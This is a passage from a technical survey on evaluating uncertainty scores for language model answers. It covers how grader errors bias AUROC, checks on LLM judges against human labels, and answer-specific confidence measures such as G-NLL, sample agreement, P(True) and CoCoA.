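Ilia and Aziz did this with 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. A person graded the greedy answers of four models against all the listed references. Entropy over distinct wordings had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57 on the ambiguous questions and between 0.53 and 0.59 on the unambiguous ones. The difference is in the expected direction but small for sets of 100, and this entropy was the weakest of their seven scores on both kinds of question.

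Some tasks have too many right answers to list. In COLLIE, a set of constrained writing tasks, a model might have to write a sentence of a given length that contains certain words. The reference is one passage that meets the constraints, and a correct answer may have nothing else in common with it. A program can check the constraints directly, so Ielanskyi and colleagues compared language model judges with such a program. The judges did badly when asked whether an answer meant the same as the reference. Only the largest judges ranked uncertainty scores at all like the program did, and only when their instructions presented the reference as an example. For computer code, the researchers ran each answer against automatic tests. Verifying answers with a program, where possible, avoids the problem of incomplete references.

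Reference answers can also be wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in most of them. For a question about a Canadian-born actor in *The Eagle Has Landed*, the accepted answers included "County of Sutherland" and other names for the Scottish district. Another question asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its only accepted answer was "(Wild) at", presumably a mangled "wild cat". A third asked who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without saying which year. These are the worst cases in a large dataset, so we can't tell from them how common such faults are, but they do show that disagreement between judges is an easy way to find them.

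### Random errors pull AUROC towards chance

Suppose a grader flips each correctness label with probability $p$, whatever the question and whatever the uncertainty score. Ielanskyi and colleagues give the resulting AUROC as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p.$$

With $p = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74.

The formula follows from treating the measured AUROC as the chance that the score ranks an answer the grader marks right above one it marks wrong. With probability $(1-p)^2$ both labels are true, and this chance is the true AUROC. With probability $p^2$ both labels are false, so the answer marked right is actually the wrong one, and the chance is one minus the true AUROC. In the remaining cases only one label is false, so the answers are both right or both wrong. The score can then rank them only by luck, and the chance is 0.5. Weighting each chance by the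 probability of its case and adding the results gives the formula.

Those probabilities hold only if right and wrong answers are equally common, an assumption that Ielanskyi and colleagues state in their appendix. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the grader mislabels 10% of each group. It marks 740 answers as right, and 720 of them are. It marks 260 as wrong, but 80 of those, nearly a third, are right.

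Santilli and colleagues derive a more general formula that allows for this. If $a$ is the share of answers marked right that are truly right, and $b$ is the share of answers marked wrong that are truly wrong, it simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC} - 0.5)(a + b - 1).$$

Here $a$ is 720/740 and $b$ is 180/260, so an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.70 instead of 0.74. Santilli and colleagues call $a$ and $b$ the true positive and true negative rates, but those names usually mean the share of right answers that the grader accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Both of those shares are 0.9 in this example, so using them in the formula by mistake would give 0.74 again.

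The same error rate does more damage when the model is more accurate. The table shows what becomes of a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Truly right answers | 5% of labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 94% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The last row is realistic, since Ielanskyi and colleagues report 94% accuracy for an instruction-trained Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, where models answer questions about a passage. If two models have equally good uncertainty scores but one answers more questions correctly, an imperfect grader can make the more accurate model's scores look worse.

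On average over many questions, random errors don't change which score is best as long as $a + b$ is above 1, because they shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. But they also shrink the gaps between scores, so a tester needs more questions to detect those gaps. In the 80% example, a true gap of 0.05 becomes 0.033.

### When the errors follow the score

Grading errors are rarely spread this evenly. In the following example, each correct answer contains a one-word reference, and the grader is ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, which accepts these answers only if they have five words or fewer. One uncertainty score is the number of words in the answer, and the other separates correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly.

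| Truly | Words in the answer (length score) | Perfect score | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 0.2 | Right |
| Right | 12 | 0.1 | Wrong |
| Wrong | 4 | 0.8 | Wrong |
| Wrong | 11 | 0.9 | Wrong |

With true labels, length has an AUROC of 0.5 and the perfect score has an AUROC of 1. One grading error reverses this ranking. With the grader's labels, the AUROC of length rises to 1 because the only answer marked right is also the shortest. The AUROC of the perfect score falls to 0.67 because it gives the lowest uncertainty to the long correct answer, which the grader marked wrong.

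Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real tests. They ran eight uncertainty scores and seven graders on four question-answering datasets with four models of about seven billion parameters, and asked each model to answer in one short but complete sentence. They also added answer length as a baseline score. Length was competitive with the uncertainty scores when the graders used word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when language models judged the answers.

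Many uncertainty scores depend partly on answer length, and sequence probability assigns more uncertainty to longer answers. ROUGE-L F1 also gives longer answers lower grades, so when it is used as the grader, sequence probability gets credit for predicting grading mistakes. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this inflated the ranking of sequence probability in an earlier benchmark. The relative rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers changed a great deal when they changed the grader.

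Rare words may have the same effect as length, by making a model less certain and its answer less likely to overlap with the reference. A classifier trained on one grader's labels to predict correctness could also learn that grader's mistakes, and would then look better in a test with the same grader.

Santilli and colleagues are particularly concerned about using one language model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty score, although they expect the judge's low error rate to limit the harm. Ilia and Aziz report what seems to be an example, in which Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and graded answers to TriviaQA questions. The wrong answers it accepted tended to have a high length-corrected probability, which made that score look better than it was. This evidence comes from about a hundred answers and one model, so it supports caution but doesn't prove that self-grading caused the problem.

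Ielanskyi and colleagues also offer a formula for systematic errors, but it leaves out much of this effect. It assigns 0.5, by symmetry, to every pair in which only one label is false. This is right only if misgraded answers have the same distribution of scores as correctly graded answers with the same true label. In the four-answer example, the formula gives 0.83 for both length and the perfect score, but the actual values are 1 and 0.67.

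### Picking a grader, and averaging several

If the grader affects the ranking, researchers can make an uncertainty score look better by choosing the grader. To measure how much better, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 scores reached the top three on their question-answering tests. They used the average over several language model judges as the reference, then compared it with the most favourable grader for each score.

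| Uncertainty score | Share of top-three places, reference graders | Share with a favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Probability of its least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |

Thirteen of the 14 scores improved. A researcher who tries a few thresholds and keeps the one that gives sensible-looking results may get a similar effect without cheating.

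Their remedy is to compute AUROC separately with each of several judges' labels and average the results. They used judges from the Llama 3, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with two sets of instructions and different sampling temperatures. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, enough to hide many of the differences that papers report. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Grading their whole set of experiments cost only about $40, because each judge's reply is a few tokens long.

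The halving follows from how Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated the spread: they repeatedly drew at random from 14 stored judge results. The standard deviation of an average of $n$ such draws is always that of a single draw divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so averaging four draws must halve it. The calculation shows how quickly the average settles on the mean of those 14 results, but not whether that mean agrees with human judgments.

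Averaging AUROCs across judges also doesn't correct the bias towards 0.5 caused by label errors. If each judge randomly flips 10% of labels, and half the answers are right, a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 on average for each judge, and the mean over a hundred such judges is still 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each label works better in this case. With three judges whose errors are independent, the majority label is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which brings the AUROC back up to 0.78. The improvement will be smaller with real judges, because a faulty reference answer misleads all of them at once. Reporting both the mean and the majority-vote AUROC would be easy, since they use the same judge calls.

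AlignScore matched human verdicts well in Santilli and colleagues' study, but in Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests it ranked uncertainty scores differently from every other grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues had no human labels to compare it with, so their result doesn't show that AlignScore was wrong. They used its smaller version with default settings and think that adjusting it might help. Researchers may still need to check a grader in each new study, even if it worked well in an earlier one.

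### Why the best scores suffer most

Ilia and Aziz checked automatic graders against human labels. They took greedy answers from four models to three sets of 100 questions. For each of the twelve combinations of model and question set, they computed AUROC for seven uncertainty scores, once with human labels and once with each grader's labels. They sorted the graders by F1, which balances the share of right answers a grader accepts against the share of its accepted answers that are right. They classed graders with an F1 above 0.7 as good and those below 0.3 as bad.

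The table averages their results over the combinations. It shows how far automatic grading moved the AUROC of the scores that ranked first, fourth and last under human grading.

| Grader | Best score | Fourth of seven | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Medium | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Bad | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

With human labels, the best uncertainty score averages 0.78 and the worst 0.58. With bad graders, the same two scores average 0.65 and 0.70, so on average their order reverses. Good graders distort the results much less, but for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA they still lowered the best score from 0.92 to 0.81 on average.

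Random errors alone would produce part of this pattern, since they lower the highest scores most. Some of it may also be luck. The score that ranks first on a hundred answers has probably benefited from chance, and would tend to do less well with any other set of labels. Neither explanation accounts for the worst scores rising well above their true values, because random errors can only pull them down towards 0.5. A rise like that requires grading errors that correlate with the score. In nine of the twelve combinations, the worst score was entropy over distinct wordings, and exact match, one of the bad graders, is just as sensitive to wording. A model that reliably gives a bare one-word answer will have low entropy and also pass exact match.

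A good F1 doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Among graders with F1 values of about 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of uncertainty scores much better than others. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the three best graders had similar F1 values but made different mistakes. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 penalized the model's confidence stated in words more, while GPT-5.4 mini penalized sequence probability more.

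Two graders can have the same F1 but affect AUROC very differently. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. One grader rejects 16 of the right answers at random and makes no other mistakes. Its F1 is 0.89, and its errors lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.67. Another grader accepts every answer. Its F1 is also 0.89, but AUROC can't be computed because it marks no answers wrong.

Santilli and colleagues recommend language model judges where possible, and advise checking them against people before using them on a new task. Ilia and Aziz agree that the check is necessary but argue that agreement on labels isn't enough. They want testers to calculate AUROCs and rankings for the study's own uncertainty scores, once with the judge's labels and once with people's, and compare the results. A language model judge is the sensible default because it makes fewer errors and depends less on length, and the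 further check is meant to catch any remaining errors that favour one of the scores.

Ilia and Aziz found that fairly few human labels were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. But a hundred labels are too few to distinguish close scores, because with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

### A procedure for choosing and checking a grader

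A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Use a program to check answers wherever the task allows it. Otherwise, collect as many valid reference answers as possible and set ambiguous questions aside for separate analysis.
2. Choose a language model judge from a different family than the model under test, and give it the question and all the references. Fix the instructions, and any thresholds, before computing AUROC for any uncertainty score.
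3. Run several judges or sets of instructions on every answer. Read the questions on which they disagree most, and repair or remove those with faulty references, without looking at the uncertainty scores.
4. Have people grade a random sample of at least a hundred answers for each model and dataset, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Have two people grade some of them to measure how far they agree. If the model is very accurate, add extra answers that the judge marked wrong, because a few right answers among them do most of the damage, and weight the results to allow for this.
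5. Count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to use these two error rates to correct a model's measured accuracy.
6. Compute AUROC for every uncertainty score on the human-graded sample, once with the human labels and once with the judge's. Include answer length as a baseline. If one score gains or loses much more than the others, look at the misgraded answers and at the uncertainty it gave them.
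7. Report the results for each judge as well as their average, and give the instructions, thresholds and error rates alongside them.

The correction in the fifth step can be large. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would then appear to be 60% accurate, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would appear to be 84% accurate. If $r$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, the true accuracy is $(r - 0.3)/0.6$.

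AUROC needs a separate correction. Solving the general formula for random errors gives the true value as $0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} - 0.5)/(a+b-1)$, which corrects the earlier example's 0.70 to 0.80. The correction is safe only if the sixth step shows no sign that the errors correlate with the score. If they do, it would enlarge the distortion along with the signal, and the tester needs a better judge or more human labels.

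## Measuring confidence in the graded answer itself

The simplest way to avoid a mismatch between the correctness label and the uncertainty score is to measure confidence in the graded answer itself. Adding that answer to the samples before computing the entropy only partly does this. Several other measures score the answer directly, and some need no samples.

### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

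*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) separates uncertainty, $U(x)$, which depends only on the question $x$, from confidence, $C(x,s)$, which also depends on a particular response $s$. Entropy measures uncertainty in this sense, and the probability of a response measures confidence.

The paper tests $U(x)$ and $C(x,s)$ against different targets. $U(x)$ is the same for every response to a question, so it should predict the average accuracy of the sampled responses, while $C(x,s)$ should predict whether the response $s$ is right. The graded answers are the samples themselves, so each one has its own $C(x,s)$. The usual test of entropy instead measures how well $U(x)$ predicts whether a single response is right.

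The toy model from earlier has three replies that a tester might plausibly grade:

| Graded answer | Entropy over cities | Sequence probability | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, Lyon (greedy) | 0.976 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| b, Paris | 0.976 | 0.350 | 0.575 |
| c, Paris | 0.976 | 0.225 | 0.575 |

Sample agreement, the probability that a randomly sampled answer means the same as the graded answer, clearly separates the wrong answer from the right ones. Sequence probability clearly separates the wrong answer from one wording of Paris but barely separates it from the other.

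### The probability of the answer

Sequence probability requires the least computation of these measures because it uses only the token probabilities from the run that produced the answer. Its main weakness is that it measures confidence in a particular wording of the answer, as the two rows for Paris show.

Length causes a related problem. If a model gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.95, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.60, the same as a bare one-token name that the model considers only 60% likely. Correcting for length, by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, raises the sentence's score to 0.95. But if one of the ten tokens is a name with a probability of 0.3, the corrected score is still 0.85, because the other nine tokens raise the average. The doubtful sentence therefore ranks above the bare name. Without the correction, it scores 0.19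 and ranks below the bare name.

In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, the better version depended on which answer they graded.

### A theoretical case for the greedy answer's probability

Researchers long used sequence probability as a rule of thumb, and many papers on entropy left it out of their comparisons. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation*, gave it a theoretical basis. They call their score G-NLL, for the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer:

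$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \max_{y_t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The derivation starts from scoring rules, which grade a predicted distribution $P$ against the outcome $y'$ that actually occurs. A rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. If the outcomes come from the model itself, its expected penalty is

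$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim P}\,[S(P, y')].$$

With the logarithmic rule, $S = -\ln P(y')$, this expectation is the entropy. The zero-one rule charges nothing if the outcome is the most probable sequence and 1 if it is anything else. The expected penalty is then the chance of drawing anything else:

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

Aichberger and colleagues replace this with $-\ln \max_y P(y \mid x)$, which is easier to compute for long sequences. Both expressions rise as the top probability falls, so they rank questions identically and have the same AUROC. The full derivation also has a term for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Aichberger and colleagues omit this term, as researchers working on entropy usually do, because computing it would require averaging over all the models that the training data could have produced.

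The zero-one rule printed in the paper doesn't lead to this result. Its penalty is $1 - P(y')$ when the outcome is the most probable sequence and zero otherwise, so a top probability of $p$ gives an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$. Under that rule, a model whose best answer had a probability of 0.01 would seem almost certain. The usual zero-one rule does give the stated formula, so the conclusion still holds.

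The larger difficulty is that the theory concerns the most probable sequence, which is a property of the question. In the toy model, that sequence is b followed by Paris, with a negative log-probability of 1.050, but greedy decoding finds Lyon, so G-NLL is 1.514. That is a wrong estimate of the theoretical quantity, but it is the score the tester wants if the graded answer is Lyon. If the tester graded Paris instead, G-NLL would still be 1.514 and would have the same mismatch as entropy. G-NLL's good results may be due as much to the fact that it describes the graded answer as to the scoring rule behind it.

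Aichberger and colleagues report two experiments on how well different decoding methods estimate the top probability. In artificial distributions with 20 tokens and sequences of length four, where they could compute the true values, greedy decoding came close with almost no variation, while estimates of entropy from a few samples varied widely. On TriviaQA, they computed the score from a greedy answer, a beam-search answer or a random draw. Greedy decoding did about as well as beam search, and random draws did much worse. They treat this as evidence that a random draw estimates the top probability badly. But the entropy baselines were the same for all three methods, which suggests that the graded answer was also the same. If so, the random draws did badly partly because they were often different answers from the one being graded.

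The main test used six models and three datasets, with greedy decoding for the graded answers and ten samples for discrete semantic entropy. The averages below are over the six models.

| Answers | Grader | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases | Language model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences | Language model | 0.617 | 0.606 |

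G-NLL had a higher AUROC than all five kinds of entropy in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. It lost in all three combinations that used the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B, and in two of the other five where models answered in full sentences. Its average lead is small, and on short phrases the lead is nearly twice as large when answers are graded by word overlap, a method known to favour sequence probability. The stronger argument for G-NLL is that it matches or beats entropy without sampling ten extra answers.

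Tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include all three G-NLL authors, also favoured the greedy answer's probability. Answer length did nearly as well in those tests, so some of the probability's success may reflect how length relates to correctness in their datasets.

### Agreement between the samples and the answer

Sample agreement is the average similarity between the samples and the graded answer $y^*$:

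$$A(y^*) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(y^{(i)}, y^*).$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 for different meanings to 1 for the same meaning. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses $1 - A$ as an uncertainty score and takes $s$ from a model that estimates whether one text entails another. The measure requires several samples and a way to compare meanings, but not the language model's token probabilities, so it also works for models that return only text.

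Unlike entropy, agreement detects when all the samples contradict the graded answer. If all five samples are Paris, agreement is 1 for a graded answer of Paris and 0 for Lyon. In the earlier case where entropy ranked two uncovered answers in the wrong order, agreement is 0 for both, so they tie.

Ties like this are common because, with five samples and a yes-or-no comparison, agreement can take only six values. The standard error of agreement for Lyon is 0.19, almost as large as the true value of 0.22. At temperature 0, every sample repeats the greedy answer, so agreement is always 1. This is why sampling-based measures fail at that temperature in *Generating with Confidence*.

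The definition of a match can also cause errors. Ilia and Aziz measure the share of samples that don't contradict the graded answer. "I don't know" contradicts very little, so it could get a high confidence score, even though their human graders marked refusals wrong. Requiring the samples to mean the same as the graded answer would avoid this, except when a model consistently refuses and agreement is still high.

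### Asking the model about its answer

A tester can also show the model its own answer and ask whether that answer is true. The score, P(True), is the probability of the reply that means "true". In Ilia and Aziz's version, the prompt contains the question, a list of brainstormed responses and the proposed answer, followed by the options (a) true and (b) false. They calculate the score by dividing the probability of "a" by the combined probability of "a" and "b". The method needs one more run of the model and access to its token probabilities. It also needs samples if the prompt includes them.

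Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, requires only the model's text output. Ilia and Aziz asked the model for a number between 0 and 1, with up to two decimal places, and used it as the score. A model may give many answers the same round number, which creates ties. The reply is also sampled, so a second request may return a different number.

Both methods depend on the model being able to judge its own answers. A model that has learned a misconception will probably rate it as true, and a small model may not follow the question. Results for P(True) are especially uneven. It did poorly in *Generating with Confidence*, and Fadeeva and colleagues found prediction-rejection ratios between −0.114 and 0.110 across six models, where 0 is no better than random rejection. They report 0.072 for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. With the same model, Ilia and Aziz found that P(True)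 was the best of seven scores on ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 0.79. The datasets and metrics differ, and the prompts may too, so a tester should try P(True) on the task at hand before relying on it.

### Which scores did best with human labels

Ilia and Aziz compared all of these measures using human correctness labels on greedy answers. Five of their seven scores rate the graded answer: sequence probability, its length-corrected version, sample agreement, P(True) and stated confidence. The other two are semantic entropy and plain entropy. The table gives the best and worst scores for each combination of model and question set, with their AUROCs.

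| Questions | Model | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence, 0.92 | Sample agreement, 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | Sequence probability, 0.88 | Sample agreement, 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | Sample agreement, 0.82 | Plain entropy, 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Sample agreement, 0.73 | P(True), 0.49 |
| Unambiguous | Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence, 0.78 | Plain entropy, 0.58 |
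| Unambiguous | Llama 3.2 3B | Length-corrected probability, 0.79 | Plain entropy, 0.59 |
| Unambiguous | Qwen2.5 7B | P(True), 0.84 | Plain entropy, 0.58 |
| Unambiguous | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Length-corrected probability, 0.66 | Plain entropy, 0.53 |
| Ambiguous | Llama 3.1 8B | P(True), 0.79 | Plain entropy, 0.52 |
| Ambiguous | Llama 3.2 3B | Stated confidence, 0.70 | Plain entropy, 0.55 |
| Ambiguous | Qwen2.5 7B | P(True), 0.68 | Plain entropy, 0.57 |
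| Ambiguous | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Sample agreement, 0.71 | Plain entropy, 0.50 |

An answer-specific score came first in all twelve combinations, and plain entropy came last in nine. This supports scoring the graded answer, but the evidence is weaker than twelve out of twelve may seem. Five of the seven scores are answer-specific, so a random ranking would put one of them first 71% of the time. If the combinations were independent, this would happen in all twelve about 2% of the time, but they aren't, because the four models answered the same questions.

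Plain entropy is also a weak baseline, because it counts every wording as a separate answer. Semantic entropy is the fairer comparison. It never ranked first or last, and for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.69 for sample agreement. A score that measures confidence in the graded answer can therefore do worse than one that doesn't use the graded answer at all.

No answer-specific score was consistently best either. Stated confidence, sample agreement and P(True) each came first three times, and both sample agreement and P(True) also came last at least once. Each combination had only about 100 labelled answers, so many of these rankings could change with new questions. Ilia and Aziz repeatedly drew 20 questions from each set and got similar results, but those draws came from the same 100 questions, so they can't show how the scores would rank on new ones.

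### Measuring agreement with beam search

Random sampling is wasteful when answers are short, because many samples are repeats. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has no instruction training. When the greedy answer was two to four tokens long, roughly 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. For answers of eight or more tokens, the share fell to about 17%. The frequency of repeats gives an estimate of an answer's probability, but the model's token probabilities give it exactly.

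They therefore replace the random samples with the $M$ distinct answers $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(M)}$ that beam search finds, and weight each by its probability:

$$A_{\text{beam}}(y^*) = \frac{\sum_{i} P(b^{(i)} \mid x)\, s(b^{(i)}, y^*)}{\sum_{i} P(b^{(i)} \mid x)}.$$

The graded answer is still the greedy one. In the toy model, five beams find all five sequences, so agreement is exactly 0.22 for Lyon and 0.575 for Paris. Estimates from five random samples would have standard errors of 0.19 and 0.22. Three beams find both wordings of Paris and the one for Lyon, but miss Nice, so they give 0.28 for Lyon and 0.72 for Paris. Both values are too high, but closer than three random samples would typically get.

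Beam search thus trades random error for a fixed bias. Let $m$ be the total probability of the beam answers, $d$ the difference in average agreement between answers inside and outside the beam, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of agreement for one random draw. Fadeeva and colleagues show that beam search has the smaller mean squared error when

$$(1-m)\,|d| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

They also claim that this always holds if $m > 1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, which is 0.842 for ten beams. That step is mistaken because it uses the largest possible $\sigma$, and a guarantee needs the smallest. Suppose the ten beam answers have a total probability of 0.9 and all agree with the graded answer, while every other answer disagrees. Beam search then estimates agreement as 1 instead of 0.9, an error of 0.1, while ten random samples have a standard error of 0.095. Since $\sigma$ is at least $|d|\sqrt{m(1-m)}$,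 a safe threshold is $m > M/(M+1)$, or 0.909 for ten beams. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions passed even the lower threshold. Beam search can still have the smaller error below either threshold, so the measured results matter more.

The table shows prediction-rejection ratios averaged over six question-answering datasets, with ten candidates per question.

| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Agreement, random samples | Agreement, beam search |
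|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Beam search improves agreement for every model, by 0.03 on average, though the gain for the base version of Qwen is negligible. The difference between semantic entropy and agreement from random samples is often larger. Both use ten random samples, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of relating the samples to the graded answer. Agreement performs better by 0.09 to 0.23 for the base models. Among the instruction-trained models, it performs slightly better for two and clearly worse for Gemma, where even agreement from beam search performs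 worse than plain sequence probability.

These figures depend on AlignScore as the grader. AlignScore and the similarity measure both judge whether texts support each other, so errors they share could make agreement look better than it is.

Beam search has an advantage over random sampling only when answers are short. On TriviaQA and CoQA with the base version of Gemma, the advantage became negligible when answers reached about seven tokens. A longer answer has many more possible wordings, so ten beams cover less of the total probability and random samples rarely repeat. For short answers, three to five beams gave most of the benefit on TriviaQA. A single beam is useless because it is the greedy answer, so agreement only compares that answer with itself.

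## Combining the two by products, weighted averages and trained models

The probability of the graded answer depends on its wording, and its agreement with the samples has random error, so a score that uses both might do better than either one. Some methods multiply the two measures, and others average them or train a classifier to weigh them.

Some older scores, such as semantic entropy and SAR, also combine probability with meaning but leave out the graded answer. SAR, a 2024 method that Vashurin and colleagues use as a baseline, raises a sample's probability when other probable samples resemble it and gives less weight to irrelevant tokens. It then averages the negative logarithms of these adjusted probabilities over all the samples, so the score is the same whichever answer the tester grades.

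### CoCoA and expected loss

CoCoA multiplies the graded answer's own uncertainty by the samples' disagreement with it. Vashurin and colleagues derive it from minimum Bayes risk, here stated as the lowest expected loss instead of the highest expected similarity. Let $r(y, y')$ be the loss from answering $y$ when $y'$ would have been right. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the model's own distribution stands in for it:

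$$R(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(y, y')].$$

If the risk is low, most of the other answers the model might have given are close to $y$. The risk of the graded answer can therefore serve as its uncertainty score.

Two simple losses lead to scores that have already come up. If the loss is 1 whenever the two word sequences differ, the risk is $1 - P(y \mid x)$, which ranks answers by sequence probability. If the loss is $1 - s(y, y')$, where $s$ is similarity in meaning, the risk is one minus sample agreement. CoCoA uses the loss $u(y \mid x)\,(1 - s(y, y'))$, where $u$ is any non-negative measure of uncertainty about $y$ itself. Since $u$ doesn't depend on $y'$, it comes out of the average, and with $M$ samples the score for the graded answer $y^*$ is

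$$U(y^*) = u(y^* \mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - s(y^{(i)}, y^*)\right).$$

The derivation puts both measures in one framework, but it doesn't explain why they should be multiplied, because the product is already in the loss. A loss of $u + (1 - s)$ would lead to a sum just as directly. The loss is also unusual because it depends on the probability the model assigns to an answer, whereas a loss normally describes how bad an error is. Vashurin and colleagues make no formal theoretical claims for the method, so the case for it is experimental.

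They test three versions of $u$. One is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. The second divides this by the number of tokens, which they call perplexity (strictly, it is the logarithm of perplexity). The third is the average entropy of the model's token distributions along the answer. With the first version and exact probabilities, the toy model gives these scores:

| Graded answer | Negative log-probability | Disagreement | Product |
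|---|---|---|---|
| a, Lyon (greedy) | 1.51 | 0.780 | 1.18 |
| b, Paris | 1.05 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| c, Paris | 1.49 | 0.425 | 0.63 |

The product is nearly twice as large for Lyon as for the second wording of Paris, but the two wordings of Paris still get different scores. If $u$ used the total probability of Paris, 0.575, both would score 0.55 × 0.425 = 0.24, but that would require adding up the probabilities of every wording of the answer.

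The first wording of Paris has the lowest product of all five sequences, so a program that minimised this risk would return it. With CoCoA, the graded answer doesn't have to be the one with the lowest product, so Lyon can get its own, higher score.

### Multiplying or adding

Negative log-probability has no upper limit, while disagreement can't exceed 1. Suppose a model writes a 40-token sentence with an average probability of 0.9 per token, and every sample agrees with its meaning. The negative log-probability is 4.2 and the disagreement is 0, so the sum is 4.2. The sum for Lyon is only 2.3, so adding makes the undisputed sentence look riskier than an answer that most samples contradict. Multiplying gives 0 for the sentence and 1.18 for Lyon, which correctly ranks Lyon as riskier.

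Vashurin and colleagues compared the two rules on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. They also tried a product in which disagreement is the average difference among the samples, with no reference to the graded answer. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for greedy answers, averaged over four question-answering datasets.

| Answer uncertainty | Combination | Llama | Mistral | Falcon |
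|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Sum | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.484 |
| Sequence probability | Product | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Sequence probability | Product, samples compared with each other | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| Perplexity | Sum | 0.456 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| Perplexity | Product | 0.454 | 0.494 | 0.523 |
| Perplexity | Product, samples compared with each other | 0.436 | 0.477 | 0.508 |

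The product's advantage over the sum seems to be mostly a matter of scale. With sequence probability, the product is ahead by 0.02 to 0.03. But with perplexity, whose scale is closer to that of disagreement, the sum is level or slightly ahead for all three models. Multiplying $u$ by a constant changes how much each part counts in a sum, but doesn't change the rankings a product gives. Vashurin and colleagues instead conclude that multiplying works better because a sum underemphasises the interaction between the two parts.

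The sum did worst with average token entropy, but this looks like an error in the experiment. For Mistral, the sum gets 0.169 on question answering, while token entropy alone gets 0.417 and disagreement alone 0.471. If the two scores were merely on different scales, the sum would behave like the larger one, not worse than both. When the graded answer is the most probable sample, the same sum gets a normal 0.592. A wrong sign in the greedy runs could explain the difference.

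Comparing the samples with the graded answer, and not just with each other, improves the product by about 0.01 with sequence probability and by 0.015 to 0.018 with perplexity. This gain is modest but consistent, and it requires no extra samples. It is smaller than the gains in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, probably because $u$ already describes the graded answer here.

### When one factor is close to zero

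A product is small if either factor is small. Multiplying uncertainties therefore makes an answer look safe even if only one signal is confident, while multiplying confidences makes it look risky even if only one signal is doubtful. The table below compares the two rules with an average for three imaginary answers, using one minus confidence as the uncertainty.

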